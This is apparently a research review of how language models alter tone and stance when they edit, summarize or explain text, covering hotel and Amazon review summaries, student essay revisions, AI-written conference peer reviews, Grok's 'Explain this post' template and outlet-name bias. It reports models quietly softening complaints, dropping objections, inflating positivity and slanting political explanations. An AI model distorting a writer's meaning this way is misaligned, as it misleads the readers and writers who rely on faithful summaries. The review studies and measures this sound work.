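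VADER could exaggerate the effect. If a model replaces a word on VADER's list with an equally strong word that isn't listed, the score moves toward zero. This happens to both praise and complaints, so it looks the same as compression. VADER also gives extra weight to exclamation marks and capital letters, which a model is likely to remove. Removing them does reduce emphasis, but readers may find the difference smaller than the scores suggest. Human ratings of a few hundred pairs of tweets would show how much of the effect readers notice.

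The Warwick researchers also checked whether the changes could mislead other scientists. They repeated an earlier analysis of how the COVID-19 pandemic had affected sentiment in climate tweets, first with the original tweets and then with the rephrased ones. Several relationships kept their direction but changed in strength, and some factors gained or lost statistical significance. A researcher who measures public opinion from posts could therefore conclude that the public has become calmer when the only change is that more people use writing tools. But the test replaced every tweet with a paraphrase, so the effect would be smaller if only some users rephrased their tweets.

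### When models keep or add emotion

Models can also add emotion. In the student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied, the models' edits roughly doubled both positive and negative language. The contrast with the tweets may come from the source texts, since an essay about self-driving cars is usually drier than a tweet about the end of the world. If models tend toward a moderate amount of emotional language, they would add some to a dry text and remove some from a heated one. The tasks and scoring also differed, so this is only a possible explanation. To test it directly, researchers could give the same model dry and heated versions of the same argument and score both in the same way.

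Health news is another partial exception. *HEAL-Summ* (2025) compared the emotions in news articles about topics such as cancer, addiction and vaccines with those in summaries by small models. The summaries generally kept the articles' main emotions, and fear remained prominent. Phi sometimes softened anger and slightly amplified happiness, while Qwen departed from the articles' emotions more often. The browser summaries that Xia and colleagues audited also preserved fear better than anger.

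In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues had Gemma, Claude and two versions of Llama continue or answer climate posts from Twitter and Reddit. All four models weakened negative emotions in the new text, often turning them neutral or even positive. This fits the larger shift seen in negative tweets, but it isn't the same kind of shift, because a calm paraphrase of an angry post changes what the writer expressed, while a calm reply can be polite.

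### Summaries of hotel reviews

The studies of reviews described so far used models that researchers had set up themselves. Quan and Shen (2026), of Virginia Tech, examined summaries that customers see. *Soft Deception by Design*, their set of slides hosted by the US Federal Trade Commission, compares TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels in 21 US cities with 96,630 customer reviews of the same hotels. On VADER's sentiment scale from −1 to +1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71.

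The gap, 0.23 overall, was larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. It was widest, at up to 0.45, for hotels with about 2.5 to 3 stars and shrank toward zero at 5 stars. Quan and Shen conclude that the summaries inflate sentiment most where customers most need accurate information, and they propose that the commission investigate.

But a perfectly proportional summary could produce much of this gap. Quan and Shen compared the score of one text, the summary, with the average score of many separate reviews, and these can differ even when the words are the same. VADER's formula can give a clearly positive text a score near 1 even if it includes some complaints.

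Suppose every good review scores 0.95 and every bad one −0.90. VADER's formula implies word totals of about +11.8 and −8.0. If 87% of a hotel's reviews are good, the average score is 0.71, as on TripAdvisor. Now suppose a summary is as long as one review and draws its words from the good and bad reviews in exact proportion. Its total is 0.87 × 11.8 − 0.13 × 8.0, or about 9.2, and VADER scores it 0.92. The table adds a hotel whose reviews are half good and half bad:

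| | 87% good reviews | 50% good reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the reviews | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Score of a proportional summary | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Gap | +0.21 | +0.41 |

Both gaps are close to the ones in the slides, even though the imaginary summaries do not soften the reviews at all. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. If the bad reviews had totals as large as the good ones, the evenly divided hotel would have no gap. If the better hotel's summary were half as long, it would score 0.77 and the gap would be only about 0.06. The formula also does not obviously explain why hotels with few reviews would have larger gaps once their ratings are taken into account. So TripAdvisor's summaries may well be too positive, but the 0.23 is not a reliable measure of how much.

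Scoring both sentence by sentence would make the comparison fairer. Quan and Shen list the single platform and the use of VADER among their study's limitations. The reviews also all date from November 2024 to October 2025. If TripAdvisor's summaries also drew on older reviews, some of the difference could reflect changes at the hotels.

### Which reviews a summary uses

A summary of many reviews can be too positive even if the model rewords each one fairly, because it may draw on the wrong reviews. This is a form of inclusion bias. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* that it favors sellers who cheat.

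Amazon's system finds the keywords that reviews mention most often, such as battery life, and works out whether the reviews that mention each keyword are positive or negative about it. A small language model then turns the results into a one-paragraph summary. A review that mentions several of these keywords has more influence on the summary, and a review that mentions none has no influence.

This gives fake reviews an advantage. People paid to praise a headlamp they have hardly used tend to write the same things: that it is bright, light, easy to use and good value. Real customers write about particular experiences, such as a strap that slips when it rains. Fake reviews on Amazon also tend to be longer, which gives them room for more keywords.

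Suppose a headlamp has 70 real reviews and 30 fake ones. The fake reviews are all positive and mention four common keywords each. The real ones mention 1.5 on average, and 60% of those mentions are positive. The fake reviews then supply 120 of the 225 mentions, or 53% of the material for the summary. That material is 81% positive, compared with 72% if all reviews counted equally and 60% among real customers.

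To test the idea, Zhai and Ching first used reviews that earlier studies had identified as fake or authentic. The fake reviews mentioned more of the common themes under several methods of extracting themes. They then compared products on Amazon, where they couldn't tell which individual reviews were fake. For the group with few fake reviews, they used products that Amazon sells itself, since Amazon rarely buys fake reviews. For the group with many, they used products with low credibility grades from RateBud, a site that assesses reviews. On average, each review of a suspicious product mentioned the summary's themes more often. The summaries of suspicious products were also more positive than those of other products with the same average rating and similar characteristics.

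Sales moved in the same direction. After Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, the sales ranks of its own products worsened by about 10%, while those of products with low credibility grades improved by 20% on average. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of the texts, because the two groups of products differ in many ways besides their reviews. Cheap products from outside sellers might have sold better because of lower prices or more advertising, for example.

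Selecting common themes could also make summaries too positive, even if there is no fraud and the language model has no preference for positive words. If satisfied customers tend to praise the same few features while each dissatisfied customer has a different problem, a system that looks for common themes will find the praise and miss many of the complaints. If a product has one widespread defect, the same system could give that defect more space than the scattered praise and make the summary too negative.

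Researchers can separate the effect of selection from that of rewording by scoring all the reviews, the passages the system selected, and the finished summary, each sentence by sentence. In the headlamp example, the first two scores would differ because the selected passages are more positive than the reviews as a whole. If the summary scored the same as the selected passages, the wording would be fair and the company would need to change how the system selects passages. A study that compares only the reviews with the summary, as Quan and Shen's does, combines both effects in one number.

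## Softened criticism and lost positions

Criticism in a product review mostly affects sentiment, but in an argumentative essay it supports a position. An editor who removes an objection or adds "may" to a key claim can weaken or remove the writer's position.

### The students' revisions as a baseline

Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 of the student essays on self-driving cars. Each student had written a first draft, received comments from an expert, and written a second draft. Claude Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini started from the same first drafts, sometimes with the expert's comments and sometimes without. They had five instructions:

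- **General:** revise the essay.
- **Minimal:** rewrite it at a similar length.
- **Grammar:** revise it for grammar.
- **Completion:** finish the essay from its first paragraph.
- **Expansion:** add detail and depth.

The students' second drafts provide a baseline for how much people change when they revise. The researchers measured how far two drafts differ in word choice, from 0 (the same words in the same proportions) to 1 (no words in common). The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48 and many of GPT-5-mini's scored above 0.7.

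The students' second drafts also provide a baseline for the direction of the models' edits. If the experts had told most students to answer the other side's objections, most revisions would move the same way, whoever wrote them, and a shared direction among the models' edits would not be a sign of slant. To check this, the researchers turned every draft into an embedding and plotted it on a two-dimensional map. The students' essays moved short distances in many directions. The models' general revisions moved farther, and all three models moved the essays in much the same direction, even without the expert's comments, so the comments can't be the main cause.

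Abdulhai and colleagues describe the area of the embedding map where the essays ended up as support for self-driving cars. The map can't establish that, because embeddings reflect style as well as opinion, and the models made the essays more formal. The models' general revisions cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The evidence about support for the cars comes from reading examples, not from scoring the stance of all 86 essays.

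The names of the instructions can also be misleading. The paper describes the minimal edits as only necessary corrections, but the prompt asked for a rewrite. The models' word-choice scores for these edits averaged 0.57 to 0.62, higher than Claude Haiku's score for general revisions.

The grammar prompt is closer to what a cautious user might request. Grammar edits moved essays about three times as far on the map when the model also received the expert's comments (0.033 versus 0.012 for Gemini, and 0.042 versus 0.013 for GPT-5-mini). A request to correct grammar conflicts with advice on how to revise the essay, and that conflict may explain some of the changes to arguments during grammar checks.

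### How an objection disappears

One student argued for self-driving cars because they would prevent accidents caused by distracted drivers. But the student also wrote that the cars might cost up to $100,000, that most Americans probably couldn't afford one, and that the technology could succeed only if most people on the road used it. These points imply that the technology might never succeed.

GPT-5-mini's minimal edit changed the price to "tens of thousands of dollars", the majority who couldn't afford a car to "many consumers", and the need for a majority to a remark that the safety benefits grow as more cars are automated. A reader of this version learns that the cars will be expensive at first, but not that they might fail.

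The student's second draft, by contrast, strengthened the objection. It added that some drivers fear malfunctions and concluded that the technology "might not be as successful as projected", so careful revision does not always remove an objection.

The same edit also toned down the student's enthusiasm. The student had written that traffic incidents could eventually cease and car insurance might fade away, while the model wrote that incidents could fall significantly and insurance could change. This looks more like a general softening of strong claims than a lean toward self-driving cars.

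GPT-5-mini also softened an essay on the other side. The student had concluded that driverless cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" and that time and energy would be better spent on human-driven cars and driver education. After the grammar edit, the essay still opposed the cars, but it said they were "likely" to be more of a hindrance "in the near term" and recommended continuing to test them cautiously. The model does not always soften criticism this much. Its general revision of the same draft kept the opposition and added a new argument, that high costs would make adoption unequal.

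### More positive and more negative words

Abdulhai and colleagues also counted emotional words, using a standard list. The models' general revisions raised the share of positive words by 37–54% and the share of negative words by 24–38%. The students' own revisions usually changed these shares by less than 5%.

Many general revisions were much longer than the drafts, so the number of emotional words can grow faster than their share. If an essay becomes 50% longer and its share of positive words rises by 40%, the number of positive words roughly doubles.

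Negative words also increase, so the researchers' suggestion that models recast arguments in more optimistic terms is only partly right. Suppose a draft has 5 positive and 3 negative words per 100. If the positive share rises by 45% and the negative share by 31%, roughly the midpoints of the two ranges, the new essay has about 7.3 and 3.9. It is much more emotional but only slightly more positive on balance, because the ratio of positive to negative words rises only from 1.7 to 1.8.

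These counts also don't show what happened to the criticism. "Crash" counts as a negative word even in a sentence about how self-driving cars prevent crashes. In its general revision of the essay on distracted driving, GPT-5-mini added mentions of drivers falling asleep at the wheel, injuries and fatalities, all as arguments for self-driving cars. A model can therefore weaken the case against something while using more negative words.

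### Essays that take no side

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave some participants access to a chatbot and had the others write without one. GPT-4o then labeled each essay as for, against or neutral.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the chatbot than among people who had no chatbot. This is a relative increase. For example, if 40% of the essays written without a chatbot were neutral, the share among heavy users would be about 68%.

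Random assignment makes the people with a chatbot similar, on average, to the people without one. It supports comparing everyone in the first group with everyone in the second, including people who had a chatbot and hardly used it. The 68.9% comes from a different comparison, which excludes the lighter users, who asked the chatbot only for information or advice. People chose how much to use it, so random assignment does not support this comparison in the same way.

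That choice could produce a difference even if the chatbot changed no one's position. Suppose each group has 50 people, of whom 20 are undecided about money and happiness and will write a neutral essay whether or not they use a chatbot. Undecided people may find the essay harder to write and so rely more on the chatbot. If 15 of the 20 undecided people with a chatbot become heavy users, along with 10 of the other 30, then 60% of the heavy users' essays will be neutral, compared with 40% of the essays by people without a chatbot. Heavy use would then seem to raise the share of neutral essays by half.

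The published conversations show that users sometimes ask for neutrality themselves. One heavy user asked for an introduction arguing that people need some money but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The chatbot wrote it, but had earlier given the user a list of ideas that may have influenced the request. Another asked for an objective opening, then a subjective paragraph, then a passage that combined the two.

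The lighter users' essays resembled those written without a chatbot. Asking a chatbot for information may be harmless, or people with firm opinions may have needed less help.

Unlike the rewritten political posts, these essays had no earlier version, so a neutral essay does not prove that its writer lost a position. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied as the other writers. Researchers could test for lost positions better by asking people for their opinion before they write, then checking whether readers can identify it from the essay. The main comparison would include everyone who had access to a chatbot, however much they used it.

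### AI-written peer reviews

Scientists also use models to write criticism of one another's work. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes the reviews of the papers it receives. The detection company Pangram classified all 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference and labeled 21% fully AI-generated (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*).

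Pangram's program sorts texts into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. The company tested it on reviews from 2022, and it labeled none of them as fully AI-generated. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, checked the labels against 58 cases in which authors had accused a reviewer of using AI to write a review. Pangram had labeled 50 of these reviews as fully AI-generated and two as fully human-written. Authors probably notice the most obvious cases, so the program may miss a larger share of well-disguised AI reviews.

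Abdulhai and colleagues state in their abstract that AI-written reviews gave scores a full point higher on average, but their results section lists averages of 4.43 for AI-written reviews and 4.13 for human ones. Reviewers could choose only 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, so a difference of 0.3 is equivalent to 15% of reviews being one step more favorable. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) mentions a whole-point gap in Pangram's data, but that gap is between human-written and AI-generated papers, not between the two kinds of review.

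If AI-written reviews covered better papers, they would have higher scores even if they were no more lenient. Abdulhai and colleagues addressed this by selecting about 9,000 papers that each had one fully human and one fully AI-written review. But their averages are almost the same as Pangram's for all reviews (about 4.1 and 4.4), and it is unclear from the paper whether they come from the selected papers or from all reviews. If they come from the selected papers, differences between papers can't explain the gap in scores.

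The higher scores in AI-written reviews may reflect differences between the reviewers who use AI and those who don't, even when they assess the same paper. According to Plagiarism Today, reviewers had two weeks to assess five papers. A reviewer in a hurry might use AI and also give a generous score, having noticed few faults. Emi argues that if reviewers used AI only to phrase their own opinions, AI-written and other reviews would have the same average score, so reviewers must be using AI to judge the papers. That conclusion holds only if the people who use AI would otherwise be as strict as everyone else.

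Baumann and colleagues had models review 60 randomly chosen papers from the conference without human reviewers. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, compared with 4.3 from the conference's reviewers, even though the models were told to keep very high standards. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also found that GPT-5 scored papers from this conference too favorably. Models therefore tend to be lenient, which can explain the higher scores in AI-written reviews without any differences between papers or reviewers.

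The small size of the actual gap is harder to explain. Most people who submitted AI-written text may still have chosen the score themselves. If each of them either kept their own score or adopted a model's score between 6.1 and 7.3, only about 10% to 15% would need to have adopted the model's score to produce a gap of 0.3. They may also have used prompts that made the models harsher.

The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that earlier informal analyses had found AI-written reviews to be harsher, not more lenient. It also describes a promising paper that its authors withdrew after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram labeled as fully AI-generated.

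The subject of the criticism changed more clearly than its severity. GPT-4o picked out up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review of the selected papers. This table gives the percentage of reviews that mentioned each one, calculated from the published frequencies:

| | Human reviews | AI-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Strengths** | | |
| Clarity | 17% | 12% |
| Relevance | 10% | 7% |
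| Reproducibility | 2% | 4% |
| **Weaknesses** | | |
| Lack of clarity | 14% | 6% |
| Writing and presentation | 12% | 4% |
| Generalization | 11% | 18% |
| Scalability | 3% | 7% |

Human reviewers complained much more often than AI reviewers that a paper was hard to follow. The AI-written reviews more often asked whether a method would work in other settings or on a larger scale, which a reviewer can ask about almost any paper. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, 22% of Claude's reviews contained the words "how does the method handle". An author who receives only this kind of criticism may never learn that readers can't understand the paper.

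Because of the three-weakness limit, the table can't show whether the AI-written reviews contained less criticism overall. It also can't show that a model softened a reviewer's opinion, because nobody knows what these reviewers thought before they used AI. Comparing their private notes with the finished reviews would distinguish opinions that a model weakened from opinions that the reviewer never formed.

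### Personal stories from a greater distance

A model can also weaken a text by making the writer seem less involved. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. One prompt asked the models to improve the story, another to rewrite it, and a third to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

Van Nuenen uses "stance" to mean how narrators position themselves toward their own experience, not whether they are for or against something. When asked to improve a story, the models described events as they happened less often and used more phrases such as "looking back". They also used more abstract nouns and fewer words such as "because". Emotional words became 14% more common, though the narrator could seem more distant from the emotion.

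In one story, a person describes a breakup in long, breathless sentences and ends with "I can't stop crying". GPT-5.4 split the account into orderly sentences and changed the ending to "I cannot stop crying". These changes kept the meaning but made the writer sound calmer.

If models treat complaints the same way, a complaint could keep its facts but lose some of its urgency and the reasoning that connects the harm to its cause. The stories do not show whether this happens. They also have no human revisions for comparison, so some of the changes may be ones any editor would make.

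Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%. The increase in emotional words shrank by about 55%, but the decline in first-person pronouns shrank by only 10% to 15%. An instruction to keep the writer's voice may therefore stop a model from embellishing a complaint but not from removing the writer's references to themselves.

### Complaints and workplace feedback

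A limited search found no direct test of whether models soften complaints, workplace feedback or critical reports when asked for ordinary editing. The closest match is *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), a study of how feedback affects machine translation. The researchers had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b paraphrase 29,400 comments about translations in positive, neutral or negative tones, with instructions to keep the score, the main problem and the recommendation the same. Because the researchers requested the changes in tone, the study doesn't show whether models soften criticism when nobody asks them to.

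The negative product reviews that became positive summaries show that criticism can disappear, but summaries have to leave things out. A complaint also has parts that a sentiment score can't measure. Suppose a tenant writes:

> You have ignored the leak for six weeks. Fix it by Friday or I will report you to the city.

A model asked to make this more professional might return:

> I wanted to follow up on the leak, which has been an issue for some time. I would appreciate your help in resolving it soon.

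The rewritten complaint is more polite, but it has lost the accusation, the deadline and the threat, so a landlord could reasonably put it aside for another week. To test for such losses, researchers could collect real complaints, have both people and models edit them, and ask recipients what the writer wants, by when, and what will happen otherwise. They would need to run the same test on letters of praise to learn whether models weaken only criticism or all strong opinions.

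## Causes of the lean and attempts to remove it

When a model shifts posts toward feminism or removes an objection from an essay, the cause could be the text it learned from, the later training that made it a helpful assistant, the instructions a company gives it, or something in the input, such as a newspaper's name. The remedy depends on the cause. A company can rewrite an instruction in minutes, but it can't easily change what a model learned from billions of web pages.

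To isolate a cause, researchers have to change it while keeping everything else the same. They can do this easily with instructions and inputs, but it is hard with training because training a large model is expensive and companies often release only the finished version.

### Training text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and at this stage it is called a *base model*. If that text presents one side's arguments more often or more favorably, the model's summaries may do the same.

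Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, looked for such a lean in nine versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, which date from 2019 and 2020. They gave the models sets of tweets labeled left or right, then used a classifier to label each sentence of the summaries. Their measure is a kind of signed shift:

bias = ½ × [(*L* − *R* in the tweets) − (*L* − *R* in the summary)]

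*L* and *R* are the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning material, so the bias runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A summary is unbiased if it represents each side in the same proportion as the tweets do. If half of the tweets lean left but 60% of the summary's sentences do, the bias is −0.1.

Most of the models were already biased before they were trained to summarize tweets about COVID-19 and politics, which suggests that the bias came from the text they had learned from earlier. The summarization training made the bias stronger. Training only a few added layers and leaving the rest of the model unchanged increased the bias less, although this method depended more on having a variety of topics in the training data.

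These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and today's chatbots can summarize tweets without special training. The results also can't show what training on human preferences does, because the extra training only taught the models to write summaries.

More recent evidence about training text is indirect. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar leans in models from different companies and suggest that overlapping internet data could be the reason. But companies also use similar methods in later training, which could explain the similarity too.

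### Training on human preferences

Companies turn a base model into a chatbot by training it on example conversations and on ratings that people or other models give its answers. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared base models with chatbots in four ways. He counted phrases typical of each US party, had GPT-4o-mini label the models' policy recommendations, measured sentiment toward 290 public figures, and gave the models three political-orientation tests.

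All 20 chatbots leaned left on the combined measure. The base models also leaned left on average, but each scored as less biased than the least biased chatbot. Later training therefore seems to strengthen an existing lean. However, Rozado warns that base models often write incoherently, which could hide a stronger lean.

This comparison also tested the models' own stated views rather than their summaries of other people's. A more direct test would have the base and chatbot versions of one model summarize the same columns, with the base version first given a few examples of the task. If only the chatbot's summaries leaned, the later training would be the likely cause.

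### One line in X's instructions

The effect of a company's instructions is easier to isolate. xAI, which makes Grok, publishes the template for X's "Explain this post" feature, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could copy it and change one line at a time.

They used posts about abortion from the Twitter collection in their editing experiment. They kept only posts that were still online, with no more than one from each account, and balanced the two sides. This left 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok 4.1 Fast, with access to web search and X search, explained each post five times in three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then labeled each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral:

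| Grok's claims | Pro-choice posts | Pro-life posts |
|---|---|---|
| Support the post's stance | 35% | 54% |
| Neutral | 55% | 42% |
| Oppose the post's stance | 10% | 4% |

Grok usually supported a post or stayed neutral, but it supported pro-life posts much more often than pro-choice posts. Although the posts were evenly divided between the two sides, about 32% of all the claims favored the pro-life side and 20% the pro-choice side.

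A claim could count as taking a side without expressing an opinion. One of the pro-choice examples in the judge's instructions is the statistic that giving birth is about 14 times as deadly as having an abortion. Grok could therefore produce this slant using only true facts, by choosing more that favor one side. The audit did not measure whether the claims were true.

The estimated gap in support from a mixed-effects model was 24 percentage points (95% credible interval 9 to 38). Grok also contradicted pro-choice posts more often than pro-life ones, by an estimated 4 points (1 to 8).

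X's template gives Grok four guidelines for a good explanation, including one to avoid stating the obvious. Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated the test with each guideline removed in turn to measure its effect. The guideline to include only relevant and interesting context made more claims neutral, while the guideline to use scientific studies and data made more claims take a side.

The third guideline on X's list is to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang that praises someone for holding an opinion without caring what others think.) Adding this guideline greatly increased the number of pro-life claims and reduced both pro-choice and neutral ones. It was the only guideline that significantly increased both gaps. It accounted for about 20 of the 24 points in the support gap, and without it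 neither gap was statistically significant.

This is the clearest test of any of the possible causes. The posts, the model and the judge were the same with and without the line, so a difference between pro-choice and pro-life posts can't explain its effect. Models from other companies moved posts toward abortion rights in the editing experiment, but this one sentence of instructions pushed Grok's explanations the other way.

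The test covers only one topic and 78 posts from 2016, and posts that stay online for a decade may not be typical. With so few posts, finding no significant gap once the third guideline was removed doesn't prove that Grok was neutral without it. Because the researchers removed the whole guideline, they can't tell whether Grok was responding to "based" or to the request to challenge mainstream narratives.

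The judge could be causing part of the effect. Its instructions contain five examples of claims against abortion, but two of them are identical. If GPT-5.4 tended to mislabel a certain kind of claim as pro-life, and the third guideline led Grok to make more claims of that kind, the measured effect would be too large. Human labels for a few hundred of the claims would show whether this happened.

The result applies only to the version of the template that the researchers tested, and xAI can change the template at any time. The file is public, so anyone can check whether the line is still there and rerun the test.

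xAI has used the same method on another feature. Willison (2025) quotes a company statement from July 2025 about unwanted replies by the @grok account on X. By removing instructions and testing the results, xAI traced the problem to a few lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. These were replies rather than explanations, but they too changed because of a few sentences that users normally never see.

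### The name of the newspaper

A browser that summarizes an article may also have access to the name of the newspaper that published it. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether the name affects a model's output by attributing the same articles to nine outlets. Three were on the left (such as *The Guardian*), three in the center (such as BBC News) and three on the right (such as Fox News).

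When six models had to label the articles as left, center or right, their labels moved toward the reputation of the named outlet. Invented names also had an effect. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), Qwen2.5 72B placed articles 0.36 further right when they were attributed to invented outlets such as *Patriot's Chronicle*. These outlets have no record, so the model must have responded to the words in their names. The versions with later training were more sensitive to outlet names than the base models.

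The evidence about summaries is much weaker. Park and Kim compared summaries written with and without an outlet's name. On average, the share of people and organizations that a summary presented negatively changed by 12 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures measure the size of the changes but not their direction.

The changes were also nearly the same size whatever the outlet's political leaning. In Qwen's five-sentence summaries, for example, they averaged 11.5 points with left-leaning names, 11.7 with right-leaning names and 11.8 with centrist ones. Two summaries written without any name would also differ, and the effect of the names cannot be separated from that difference without knowing its size.

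A classifier also scored the summaries' politics from 0 (left) to 2 (right):

| Model | Left-leaning outlet | Centrist outlet | Right-leaning outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Mistral Small | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Phi-4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Only Gemma's summaries leaned in the same order as the outlets' politics. In the other four models, the centrist names produced the most left-leaning summaries, which is hard to explain as a response to the outlets' reputations. The unrounded averages are all multiples of 1/90, consistent with 90 summaries in each group. If each group did have 90, Gemma's difference between left and right amounts to only six one-step changes of label.

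Five people also compared summaries of ten articles, and four of them saw a political difference between the versions more than half the time. But in one published example, three of the five judged the summary written with the right-leaning outlet's name to be left-leaning. People might also disagree about two summaries written with the same outlet's name.

Llama sometimes wrote that an article didn't fit the outlet it was attributed to. After summarizing an article about Trump's response to violence in Charlottesville, for example, it added that the article was not from Breitbart and seemed to come from a liberal source. A false source label, like a swapped politician's name, can cause a reaction that the real one would not.

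The simplest precaution is to hide the outlet's name from the model and add it to the summary afterwards. Park and Kim instead had GPT-4.1 repeatedly revise a model's instructions to make the model less sensitive to names. For Qwen, this cut their combined measure of sensitivity from 0.53 to 0.28, close to the measure's minimum of about 0.24. However, they tested the new instructions only on labeling articles, not on summarizing them.

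### Is a left-leaning model inevitable?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a harmless and honest model has to lean left. Companies train chatbots to avoid hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are central concerns of progressive politics, but not to respect authority, loyalty or sacred traditions, which matter more to many conservatives. Honesty adds to the lean because it requires a model to follow the scientific consensus, and denying climate change or that vaccines work is more common on the far right. Hagendorff therefore thinks that researchers who call the lean a defect are arguing against the goals of the training.

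Rozado argues that the lean is not inevitable, because cheap retraining on politically skewed text can make a model left-leaning, moderate or right-leaning. As a demonstration, he included two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, whose output mostly leaned in the intended directions. He recommends that chatbots be accurate about facts and neutral on lawful opinions about values.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Rozado shows that developers can change a model's politics, but does not show that the changed model remains as honest and harmless as before. Hagendorff claims only that an honest and harmless model must lean left. Researchers could test this claim by retraining a model toward the center and checking whether it gives more false or harmful answers.

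The argument that the lean is inevitable is also stronger for some questions than for others. An honest model has to say that the climate is warming, but honesty doesn't determine how high a minimum wage should be. Avoiding harm doesn't settle the abortion debate either, because one side is concerned about harm to the woman and the other about harm to the fetus.

An honest model would say that vaccines work if asked, but when summarizing a column against vaccines it would report that the columnist thinks they don't. Honesty therefore gives a model no reason to change a columnist's position in a summary, even if it makes the model's own answers lean left. Avoiding harm could still affect summaries, since a model might soften insults or leave out a hateful passage, which would alter summaries more for whichever side used more of such language.

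If Hagendorff's explanation accounted for slanted summaries and rewrites, the lean should be strongest for texts with hateful or false claims and weak for polite policy arguments. But models also moved ordinary arguments toward supporting a minimum wage and marijuana legalization. That suggests the lean comes more from a preference for one position, or for certain kinds of wording, than from a commitment to honesty.

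Rozado's argument suggests a different experiment, in which LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT summarize the same balanced set of columns. If a model's political preferences cause its summaries to lean, retraining that changes its answers should also change its summaries. The summaries would probably change less than the answers, because the models' stated opinions were only moderately related to their leans in editing. If the summaries didn't change at all, making a chatbot's answers neutral would not make its summaries more neutral.

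### Why developers need to test summaries separately

This also matters for companies' own tests. Hagendorff quotes Meta as saying that it wants its Llama models to understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue. That goal is reasonable for answers, but in a summary of the rent column it could lead the model to add a defense of the rent cap that the columnist never made.

A test of a model's answers could also miss a lean in the opposite direction, like the one against atheism in the editing experiment. To find out whether a model slants summaries and rewrites, its developer has to measure how far and in which direction it shifts texts from both sides.

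### Asking the model to be faithful

The models that edited Twitter posts leaned even though they were told not to change the meaning. Röttger and colleagues added a longer warning about political distortion, but it made little difference.

Models may slant rewrites partly because the instructions don't specify which changes matter. A request for a more engaging post calls for stronger wording, and the model has to decide how strong the wording can be before the meaning changes. It may also replace "might be useful" with "is useful" as if the two made the same claim. An instruction that names what to keep, such as the writer's conclusion, objections and degree of certainty, would at least make failures easier to check.

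Alessa and colleagues tested 18 methods for making models more reliable, of which 15 were for summaries and three for fact-checking. Some of the 15 changed the prompt, while others divided the source into parts, changed the order of its sentences or altered how the model chose each word. This table shows the percentage of review summaries whose label (positive, neutral or negative) differed from that of the review:

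| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special method | 14.9 | 14.5 | 34.5 |
| Tell the model to preserve sentiment | 24.0 | 15.2 | 25.5 |
| Have the model criticize and rewrite its draft | 23.0 | 15.2 | 22.8 |
| Summarize the beginning, middle and end separately | 20.7 | 15.1 | 22.6 |
| Shuffle the sentences | 26.6 | 21.2 | 28.2 |
| Make negative words less likely | 18.9 | 13.6 | 25.0 |

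All 15 methods helped Phi-3, which had made the most changes to begin with. All 15, including the instruction to preserve sentiment, made the smaller Llama model worse. Only three methods reduced the rate of changes for the larger Llama model, the best of them by 0.9 points. With 1,000 reviews, an improvement that small from the best of 15 methods could easily be due to chance.

The smaller Llama model got worse with five quite different prompts, and its rate was almost the same with each, between 23.0% and 24.0%. Something the prompts had in common, such as changing the length or format of the summaries, may have mattered more than their wording about bias.

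Making negative words less likely is a risky remedy. The method multiplies the probability of each negative word by 0.3, which favors positive summaries whatever the source. It may have helped the larger Llama model with reviews because many of its errors there were positive reviews that became neutral. In news interviews, where most of the changes were between negative and neutral, the method raised the rate of sentiment changes in all three models (from 21.9% to 24.9% in the larger Llama model). A company that chose this method because it worked on mostly positive reviews could end up softening complaints.

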